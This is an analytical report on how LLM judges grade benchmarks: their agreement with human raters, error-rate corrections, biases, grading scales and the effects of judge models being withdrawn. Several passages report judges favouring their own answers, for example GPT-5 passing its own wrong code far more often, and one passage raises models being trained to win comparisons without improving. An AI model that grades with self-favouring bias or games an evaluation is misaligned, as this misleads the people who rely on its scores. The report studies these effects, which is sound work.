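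Comparing a panel's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other requires answers that at least two people graded. If two people grade 100 answers each but have only 20 in common, the panel's agreement with people is calculated from 200 human verdicts, but the agreement between the two people is calculated from only 20 pairs of verdicts. A finding that the panel "matches human agreement" would then be almost meaningless. Teams short of money often give each answer to one person so they can cover more answers. This is efficient for checking the panel but provides no measure of human agreement for comparison. *MSI-Bench* got at least two independent labels for 340 of its 458 labelled criteria, which seems a sensible compromise.

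The alternative annotator test was designed for samples in which the same people grade every answer, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. Its program repeatedly draws a random set of answers and several human labels for each, replaces one label with the judge's, and checks whether agreement falls. If agreement stays about the same or rises, the judge can replace a person. About 100 answers were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

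How people choose the answers to grade is as important as how many they grade. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to a statistics program called evalstats, recommends choosing them at random and adjusting the judge's prompt on separate data. If a team rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with 50 human labels, agreement measured on those same 50 will overstate how well the judge agrees with people on new answers. The program can also use a small human sample to correct a judge's scores, but it requires at least 15 human labels. That is the minimum for the calculation to work, and far too few for a useful estimate of kappa.

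*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on random sampling when choosing which answers people grade. The program first collects artificial labels for all the answers. It then picks a small subset on which the judge's correlation with those labels is the same as on the full set, and people grade only that subset. On 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in the estimated correlation by 18.7% and the number of human labels needed by 32.5%. However, ordinary margins of error assume random selection, so they don't apply directly. A team that wants a defensible margin of error is probably safer with a somewhat larger random sample.

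Grading more answers makes each model's score more precise, but it doesn't help much in measuring whether the panel and the human raters rank the tested models in the same order. Five models give only ten pairs to compare, however many answers are graded.

### Interpreting a published figure

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes FACTS Multimodal, a benchmark of questions about images. People wrote a list of essential facts for each question, and an automated judge decides which of them a response contains. To check the judge, people marked the same facts as supported or unsupported. The the judge's and people's scores for each response, measured as the share of essential facts supported, had a Spearman correlation of 0.64, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a high degree of reliability.

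The correlation measures agreement on single responses, so it doesn't show whether the judge ranks models correctly. How good 0.64 is depends on how well people agree with each other on this task. If two people's ratings correlated at 0.5, the best possible judge would correlate at 0.71 with one of them, so 0.64 would be excellent, but it would be poor if their ratings correlated at 0.9. The correlation between two people is probably well above 0.5 here, because marking whether a response contains a listed fact is fairly objective.

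The correlation also can't show how strict the judge is, but other published figures can. Cheng and colleagues turned the shares into pass/fail verdicts with a threshold of one half. The judge passed 64.2% of the responses that people passed, and failed 82.6% of those that people failed. When the judge passed a response, people agreed 82.4% of the time. These three figures are enough to reconstruct the whole comparison, per 100 responses:

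| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 36 | 20 |
| People fail | 8 | 36 |

People passed about 56% of responses and the judge passed about 44%, so the judge was roughly 12 points stricter. Raw agreement was about 72% and kappa was about 0.45. Agreement was higher on a second check, for false claims in a response, with a kappa of about 0.56 by the same method, but the judge was again too strict, by about 7 points. The benchmark's scores are therefore probably lower than people would give, even if the ranking is right. Cheng and colleagues published enough detail to work this out, whereas many benchmarks report only the correlation.

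### Questions the judge can't answer

An average over all questions can hide a failure on the difficult ones. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 160 business and finance questions from professionals and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts graded 1,200 responses from six models, three experts to a response. The researchers then sorted the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly itself, and measured its agreement with the experts on each group. This table gives kappa for GPT-4o when it graded one response at a time:

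| What GPT-4o received | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| A reference answer written by an expert | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer to refer to, GPT-4o was barely better than chance at grading answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. A score for the whole benchmark would partly hide this, because GPT-4o graded answers to easier questions well.

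GPT-4's own solutions worked well as references in Zheng and colleagues' test, but GPT-4 could solve most of the problems in it. When GPT-4o compared two responses to a question it had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. Using an expert's answer instead raised kappa to 0.83.

A correct reference also improved grading more than a stronger judge did. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, graded better with experts' answers than GPT-4o did without them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own answers, once confirmed by experts, worked nearly as well as references written by humans. Kappa across all the judges was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with the human ones.

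Someone has to check the reference answers, though. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues reviewed were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Judges given deliberately wrong references agreed less with human ratings (kappa of 0.21) than judges given none (0.46).

The judges in this study are old, and today's models can answer most of these questions. But benchmark makers keep writing harder questions to separate the best models, and judges are most likely to get those wrong. If no reference answer is available, the human-rated sample should include many of these harder questions, and agreement on them should be reported separately.

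## How much does the choice of judge change scores and rankings?

On one benchmark, three judges graded the same answers and gave average scores of 68%, 78% and 84%. Rankings are usually more stable than scores, because a lenient judge tends to raise every model's score. Rankings are most likely to change when models have similar scores, or when a judge accepts one model's mistakes more often than another's.

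### How a judge's mistakes change a score

A judge can fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Let t be the true share of a model's answers that are good, a the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers that it fails. The reported pass rate is then

p = a·t + (1 − b)(1 − t)

The first term covers good answers that pass, and the second covers bad answers that pass by mistake. Suppose model A's true rate is 70% and model B's is 60%:

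| Judge | a | b | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.90 | 69.5% | 61.0% |
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.40 | 86.6% | 82.8% |
| Lenient, and biased towards B | 0.98 | 0.40 for A, 0.28 for B | 86.6% | 87.6% |

For example, the careful judge gives model A 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 69.5%.

If a and b are the same for both models, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by a + b − 1, which is called Youden's J. J is 0.85 for the careful judge and 0.38 for the lenient one, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5 and 3.8 points. If J is above zero, the two models stay in the same order, apart from random error. But a smaller gap takes more questions to detect. If the two models' results are independent, the gap reaches twice its standard error at about 250 questions with the careful judge and about 720 with the lenient one.

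In the last row, self-preference makes the judge pass 72% of model B's bad answers instead of 60%, and B overtakes A. Model B would draw level if b fell by 9.5 points with the lenient judge, or by about 21 points with the careful one. The same amount of bias is therefore more likely to change the ranking when the judge is poor.

A judge can also overstate the scores of weak models and understate those of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (a = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (b = 0.7). This judge gives a perfect model a score of 90% and a model that is always wrong a score of 30%. It overstates true accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%.

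### Why the same correction may not suit every model

If a and b are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

t = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The correction changes the lenient judge's score for model A from 86.6% to (0.866 + 0.40 − 1)/0.38, or 70%, which is right. But applying the same b to the judge's biased score for model B gives 72.6%. This increases B's false lead from 1.0 to 2.6 points, because dividing by a small J magnifies any error in b.

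Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this problem is real. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives J for each combination:

| Subject and judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
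| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's good answers from its bad ones. Self-preference is unlikely to be the main reason, because Mistral Large shows nearly the same difference as the Gemma judge. Gemma 3's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

The two models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts reversed their order and showed a gap of 4.6 points. In the biology data, a correction that used the same error rates for both models put the less accurate one ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each tested model before relying on a shared correction. That requires people to label answers from every model, so sharing a correction saves much less labeling.

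### Three judges on FACTS Grounding

The scores at the start of this section come from the original FACTS Grounding benchmark. Jacovi and colleagues published both each judge's error rates on human-labelled responses and the scores each judge gave to nine models, which makes it possible to check how well the formula explains the differences between judges. The scores below are averages over the nine models on the public half of the examples, before the eligibility check. The last column shows the corrected scores.

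| Judge | a | b | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.44 | 84% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.55 | 78% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.68 | 68% | 71% |

The correction reduces the spread from 16 points to about 5, so most of the disagreement about scores seems to come from differences in how strict the judges are overall. The corrected scores are probably this close partly by luck, because the estimates of b come from fewer than 70 inaccurate responses, and each corrected score could easily be 10 points off.

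The judges agreed much more on the ranking. All three put OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in the bottom two places on both the public and private halves of the examples. The top places were less stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first on the public half, where both other judges ranked it fourth, but it ranked itself fourth on the private half, so the evidence for self-preference is mixed. GPT-4o ranked itself fifth on the public half and third on the private half. Each score had a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, which is enough to reorder models this close together.

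### Harder questions need better judges

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, compared two judges on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician first reviewed all 4,428 problems and set aside 247 that a judge could not grade against a short reference answer, such as requests for proofs. Five models answered the remaining 4,181. Both GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a small model the benchmark's makers had trained as a grader, then graded the answers using the reference answers.

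The last two columns show Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in points, on the easiest and hardest quarters of the problems.

| Tested model | GPT-5 mini | Omni-Judge | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
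| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro comes first with GPT-5 mini as the judge and third with Omni-Judge, a hair behind GPT-5.

Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to find out which judge was right. After they set aside cases where the problem or the reference answer was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong 81 times and GPT-5 mini 3 times, so Omni-Judge made 96.4% of the errors. This is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate, because the judges disagreed on only 8% of GPT-5's answers and the mathematicians did not check those on which the judges agreed. They also did not check disagreements about other models' answers.

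Omni-Judge's usual mistake was failing to see that two expressions were equal. For one problem, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and the model wrote (3 + √93)/6. Omni-Judge marked this answer wrong, although the two expressions are equal. On another problem, GPT-5 simplified a long sum to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Two mathematicians, with help from several language models, had to verify that this was correct.

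Harder questions need better judges, even when the judge has the reference answer, because comparing a response with that answer can require a fair amount of mathematics. On an easy problem, the judge may only have to compare two numbers.

Two judges can give a model similar scores even if one of them makes many mistakes. Omni-Judge's and GPT-5 mini's scores for GPT-5 differ by only 1 point, or about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have failed roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini passed, and passed roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini failed. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are taken as correct, Omni-Judge's a is about 0.95 and its b is about 0.77.

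With those rates, Omni-Judge would have given Gemini 3 Pro about 87% and kept it in first place. It actually gave Gemini 83%, so it must have made mistakes at different rates on Gemini's answers, perhaps because Gemini more often writes its answers in a form unlike the reference. The ranking changed because of this difference between tested models, not because of Omni-Judge's general strictness.

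Judge errors also matter more as models improve. If a judge passes only 95% of good answers, a perfect model scores 95%, and the judge's errors can make the benchmark seem to have reached its limit.

Replacing a judge won't reveal mistakes that both judges make. Some of the problems set aside referred to a missing picture. For 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. As judges, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

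### How large are the biases?

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, criticise existing measures for confusing self-preference with real differences in quality. *Play Favorites* used expert human ratings to account for quality and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of their model families.

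The FACTS Grounding scores allow a similar check without human ratings. The three judges were also among the tested models, so each graded itself and the other two. Averaged over both halves of the examples, they gave themselves 82.9% and each other 80.9%. Each of the three has the same weight in both averages, as a judge and as a tested model, so differences in the judges' strictness and the models' quality cancel out. The 2.0-point gap is an estimate of self-preference, somewhat below the 3.23% that Jacovi and colleagues report.

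On HealthBench, the medical benchmark where GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points, Pombal and colleagues found that the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11, after adjusting for its general leniency. Only part of this is self-preference. Four judges from the Llama and Qwen families also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, and Gemma 3 4B underrated GPT-5 by 12.5. A judge with a low J narrows the gaps between models' scores in this way, which probably explains about a third of the 11 points. The Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

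The most striking difference was on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own incorrect solutions as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on that benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio is high partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' incorrect solutions, and the effect on scores may have been small.

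*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges for other biases, using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, each pair gave the same content once in plain prose and once in Markdown, a simple way of adding headings, bold text and lists. Another set paired an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added no facts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus how often it preferred the other. Zero means no bias, and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer.

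| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

People may also find formatted text easier to read, so two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The check was small, but the gap is large. The judges differed more on length. Three preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer, and all five usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete.

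Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 for every judge, but measured it with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as ties. Order seems to matter more when the answers differ. Claude Sonnet 4 compared MT-Bench answers in both orders, and any change of verdict counted as a tie. Under this rule, 32.8% of the comparisons ended in ties. A prompt that asked for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning cut this to 12.5%, which suggests that many of the original ties came from verdicts that changed with the order.

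Changing the prompt and the number of answer orders changed which judge agreed with people most often. With a minimal prompt and the answers shown in one order, Claude agreed with people on 58.0% of MT-Bench comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 66.0%. With the longer prompt and both orders, Claude reached 69.5% and Gemini 65.5%. A comparison of judges therefore applies only to the prompts and answer orders the researchers used.

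### When does a ranking survive a different judge?

If a judge's bias adds d points to one model's reported score, the formula implies that the model can overtake another whose true score is up to roughly d/J points higher. A 4-point bonus, like GPT-5's on HealthBench, could offset a true gap of 5 points if the judge's J is 0.8, or 10 points if it is 0.4.

Changing the judge should leave most rankings the same if the models' scores are far apart, both judges can grade the questions competently, and neither judge makes very different mistakes on different models' answers. The order of the top few models is often the most likely to change because their scores tend to be close together.

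The last condition is the hardest to check. Agreement on single answers does not establish it, as Gera and colleagues argued in *JuStRank*. Success on another benchmark doesn't either, since Norman and colleagues found that a judge can do well on one benchmark and badly on the next. A simple test is to compare two judges' pass rates for each tested model, just as one would compare a panel's pass rates with people's. On the hardest Omni-MATH problems, Omni-Judge's pass rate was 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini's when grading Gemini 3 Pro, but 4 points higher when grading Kimi K2 Thinking. When the gap between judges varies this much from model to model, someone needs to check the disputed answers before publishing the ranking.

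Even a very poor judge can sometimes rank models well. In one test on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Gemma 3 27B judged without reference answers and marked 91.3% of the attempted answers correct. The three weakest models were right on only 4% to 11% of the questions they attempted, but Gemma passed about 78% to 92% of their answers. It passed about 98% to 99% of the answers from the three strongest models, which were right on 45% to 54%. Gemma's scores were far too high, but they still placed the weak models below the strong ones.

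### How much does the grading scale matter?

Pass/fail grading avoids the choice of a scale, but many judges give numerical scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of toxicity, summarisation and chat. Judges and students could give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in range. The table gives the intraclass correlation between each judge's scores and the average human score, where 1 is perfect agreement.

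| Judge | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, the best and worst judges were 0.22 apart, while changing the scale changed any one judge's result by at most 0.07. The scale could still change which judge looked better. DeepSeek was well ahead of Mistral on the 0–5 scale and slightly behind it on the 0–100 scale.

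Li and colleagues conclude that a 0–5 scale works best overall, with a correlation of 0.853 between the average judge and the average person, compared with 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. The advantage over 0–100 is small for a sample of 150 items. The correlation for 0–10 may be lower partly because people agreed with one another slightly less on that scale. The best scale also depended on the task, with 0–10 best for MT-Bench's chat replies and 0–100 best for rating how similar two sentences are.

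The same judge's scores on different scales are not always interchangeable. After the researchers converted all scores to a common range, the average judge's correlations between the three scales were at least 0.94 for sentence similarity and toxicity, but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.48. Converting 8 out of 10 to 4 out of 5 is therefore risky on subjective tasks, because the judge might not have given a 4 on the five-point scale.

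### What if judges compare answers instead of grading them?

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether comparing answers puts models in the same order as their accuracy. They used five benchmarks with known correct answers, including GSM8K and SimpleQA, but did not show those answers to the judge. For each question, the judge saw two models' answers and chose the one it was more confident was correct. A Bradley–Terry model, similar to the Elo ratings used in chess, then turned the results into a ranking. It gives each model a strength θ such that

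P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i))

If one model's strength is 1 higher than another's, it should win 73% of their comparisons. The program calculates the strengths that best fit all the results.

With OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy ranking on four of the five benchmarks. Only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The researchers had made the task easier by removing models whose accuracy was within 1 point of another model's, but putting many of them back on GSM8K lowered the Kendall correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82.

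They also had each judge grade single answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, again without a reference answer. The table gives Kendall correlations with the accuracy ranking:

| Judge | Comparing, all five benchmarks | Grading, all five benchmarks | Comparing, SimpleQA | Grading, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
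| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

Grading answers and comparing them work about equally well for strong judges, but grading takes fewer calls. Comparing worked better for three of the four judges that could answer fewer than 10% of SimpleQA's questions themselves. One likely reason is that a judge's general leniency applies to both answers in a comparison and cancels out.

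However, the SimpleQA results exaggerate this advantage. Phi-4's grading went wrong mainly because it marked 77% of non-attempts as incorrect, which penalised the Claude models for declining to answer. Phi-4 could not make that mistake in the comparisons because the researchers had removed non-attempts from them.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some basis other than correctness. These comparisons alone still gave a fairly good ranking, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons. Part of the reason is what Remeli and Hardt call "echo", where a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. Less accurate models did this more often, and judges tended to prefer answers without it.

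An experiment with o3 as the judge confirmed that echo (repeated text) makes the judge less likely to prefer an answer. Without echo, o3 preferred the first answer 65% of the time. That share fell to 29% when echo was added to the first answer and rose to 81% when it was added to the second. Echo had no clear effect when only one of the two answers was correct.

Correcting for formatting, length and self-preference barely changed the rankings. A judge can be heavily biased when two answers are equally good and still rank models well if the models' accuracies differ enough. The small change therefore need not conflict with Soumik's results, or with the finding by Pombal and colleagues that self-preference is stronger in comparisons than in pass/fail grading. Better models may also format their answers better, in which case a bias toward good formatting would sometimes improve the rankings.

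That help could disappear if developers trained their models to win comparisons. A model that stopped repeating itself would rise in the ranking without getting any more questions right. Comparisons also can't show whether the top model is any good, because one model still comes first when all of them fail. Every benchmark in the study had correct answers, so it is unclear how well comparisons rank models on essays or advice, where there is no answer key to use instead.

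## What happens when a judge model is withdrawn?

A benchmark can stay in use for years, but the commercial models that grade it are often available for only one or two. When a company withdraws a judge, the benchmark's next request either fails or goes to a newer model. The people who run the benchmark have to choose a new judge if the request fails, but they may not notice that the judge has changed if the request is redirected.

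### How much warning do companies give?

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, according to its *Model deprecations*, but in an earlier, undated version it promised six months. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, Google announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and closes the old model to new users a month before the retirement date.

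The table shows what happened to the judges of FACTS Grounding, Google's test of whether models stick to a document. The benchmark started with three judges in 2024 and switched to two others in December 2025. A dash means that Google's pages don't give the date.

| Judge | Version of the benchmark | Withdrawal announced | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | – | 24 September 2025 (Google Cloud), 29 September 2025 (Gemini API) |
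| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 (redirected) |
| GPT-5 | Second | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

GPT-4o will remain available for about a month longer than GPT-5, which replaced it as the judge on this benchmark. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and doesn't explain why it gave less than six. GPT-5 mini, the better of the two judges on Omni-MATH, shuts down on the same day as GPT-5. GPT-4.1, the strongest judge in RAND's study of rubrics, shuts down on the same day as GPT-4o. After that, researchers will find it hard to repeat those studies exactly. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them. It keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make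 the models available again, but hasn't given a date.

Moving to another platform can keep a judge model available for longer. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages, which have their own schedules. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A customer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, mentions a notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" on Google Cloud in October 2026, so the model may still be available there.

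### When the name stays the same but the model changes

Some model names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "chat-latest", which points to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI switched it to a newer model on 24 November 2026. Google changed the model behind "gemini-flash-latest" in January 2026 and again in May. If a benchmark uses such a name for its judge, the judge can change partway through a round of testing.

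Benchmark maintainers usually guard against changes to a judge by requesting a pinned version, meaning a dated release with an exact name. This prevents routine updates from changing the judge, but the company can still withdraw the release, and companies sometimes reuse even a dated name for a different version. In May 2025 Google pointed "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" to a version released that month, and in June to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro. A benchmark that had pinned the March release would have had three different judges in about three months.

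Google has since done this with stable models too. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September 2026 it told users that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on 2 November. Since 1 December it has sent requests for 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

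Both of those models are FACTS judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades FACTS Grounding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades FACTS Parametric, a test of factual knowledge. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge for FACTS Search, on 1 June 2026. Google can presumably keep running its own models internally. But an outsider who grades the public questions through the Gemini API, using the published judge names, now gets an error for Gemini 2.0 Flash and verdicts from the wrong model for the other two, which is more harmful because those verdicts can end up in a score.

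Providers can also withdraw settings. RAND set its judges' temperature to zero to make them less random. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and Google has dropped it for the models that replace Gemini 2.5. A team that replaces a judge with a newer model from either company may therefore be unable to keep its original temperature.

### The new judges on FACTS Grounding

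In December 2025 Cheng and colleagues introduced FACTS Grounding v2, which uses the same documents and requests as the original. They replaced the judges Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly revised the judges' prompt. The score is still an average of the judges' separate scores, so a panel of two doesn't need a rule for ties.

Cheng and colleagues say they changed the judges to improve the grading. By the time they published, Google and Anthropic had withdrawn two of the three original judges, but the paper doesn't give that as a reason. *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Google DeepMind's public announcement, calls v2 an "extended" benchmark and doesn't mention the new judges. Only the grading had changed, not the questions, but a reader of the announcement could easily conclude the opposite.

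The researchers chose the new judges by comparing 13 combinations of judge and prompt on 320 responses that people had rated. They again used macro-F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight. The other columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply that people rated 252 responses accurate and 68 inaccurate.

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 | Accurate responses passed | Inaccurate responses failed | All responses passed |
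|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 56.9 | 99% | 15% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 59.7 | 88% | 29% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 53.2 | 79% | 28% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 65.3 | 83% | 49% | 77% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 65.2 | 73% | 68% | 64% |

The old Gemini judge passed nearly every response, including 58 of the 68 inaccurate ones. It still had the highest raw agreement with people of all 13 combinations, at 81%, because most of the responses were accurate. A judge that passed every response would have scored 79%. Choosing the judge by raw agreement would therefore have kept this one despite its errors.

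The new judges are better at telling good responses from bad. Youden's J, the fraction of the true gap between two models that remains in a judge's scores, averages 0.36 for the new judges and 0.13 for the old ones. But the new judges' overall pass rate is no closer to the human rate of 79%. The old judges passed 86% of the responses on average, about 7 points too many, and the new judges passed 70%, about 8 points too few.

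Most of the added strictness seems to come from the prompt. GPT-5 passed 88% of responses with the old prompt, slightly more than GPT-4o, and 64% with the new one. Cheng and colleagues list two conflicting results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the old prompt, but it was more lenient in both than with the new one. If they had published only the two final panels, readers would probably have attributed the difference to the models.

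The test is small, and the researchers chose the best combinations using the same responses on which they report scores, so the roughly 5-point advantage in macro-F1 over GPT-4o could be partly luck. It is also unclear why the old judges failed only 15% to 29% of inaccurate responses here, when they failed 44% to 68% in the original 2024 test. One difference is that the 2024 test used the best prompt for each judge. The new responses may also come from newer models, whose mistakes are harder to spot, but the paper doesn't identify the models that wrote them.

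The published leaderboards can't be used to measure how much the change moved any one model's score, because they have no models in common. The original paper tested models from 2024, and all fifteen models in the new ranking came out in 2025. The top score fell about 9 points, from 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new panel scored the 320 rated responses about 16 points lower than the old one did, which is more than enough to explain the fall without Google's models having become worse at sticking to a document.

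It may also have become easier to disqualify a response. Previously, all three judges had to agree that it was ineligible. If the new panel's decision must still be unanimous, only two judges now have to agree.

Anthropic's models also lost the judge from their own family. In the original scores, each judge appeared to favour itself by about 2 points. If the new judges favour their own companies' models by the same amount, Google's and OpenAI's models each gain about 1 point on average and Anthropic's gain nothing. That could change the order of models with close scores, but it is much smaller than GPT-5's 7.5-point lead over the best Claude model.

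### Other documented changes

Benchmark makers sometimes change the judges' instructions but keep the same judges. Wisedocs, a company that builds AI tools for insurance claims, did this in August 2026 with a benchmark of questions about long medical records. According to *MLCR v1.1*, three judges check whether each answer is accurate and complete. In the first version of the prompt, missing details were one reason to fail an answer for accuracy. In the new version, they count only against completeness. Under the new prompt, judges should also check facts against the medical record instead of treating the reference answer as the final authority.

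The benchmark used to reject answers more than three times as long as the reference answer, and now allows five times. Wisedocs also corrected some reference answers. The same answers could therefore score higher on the new version. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so giving the new version its own number was the right decision.

The judges agreed much more under the revised prompt. On a calibration sample, agreement about accuracy between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 rose from 12.9% to 62.3%, and between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 from 12.5% to 47.9%. Wisedocs doesn't say how it calculated these figures. If they are simple agreement on pass/fail verdicts, 12.9% is far below the 50% expected from coin flips, so the sample may consist of unusually contentious answers. Wisedocs also doesn't report the judges' agreement with people, and a prompt can make judges agree more without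 making their verdicts more correct.

For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues adapted the grading prompt from SimpleQA. They changed its examples and added a fourth verdict, "unknown", for cases where the judge can't determine whether the answer matches the reference. They considered a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, but it gave the same ranking as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. They therefore kept the single judge and averaged three of its verdicts per answer.

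Their reason was that one judge is easier to maintain, and retirement dates support this. If each judge lasts about 15 months and retirements are evenly spaced, a panel of three loses a member about every five months.

### Replacing one judge out of three

A majority vote limits how many verdicts each of these replacements can change. In a panel of three, the two remaining judges already have a majority when they agree, so replacing the third can change a pass/fail verdict only where they disagree. If they disagree on 12% of answers, at most 12% of verdicts can change.

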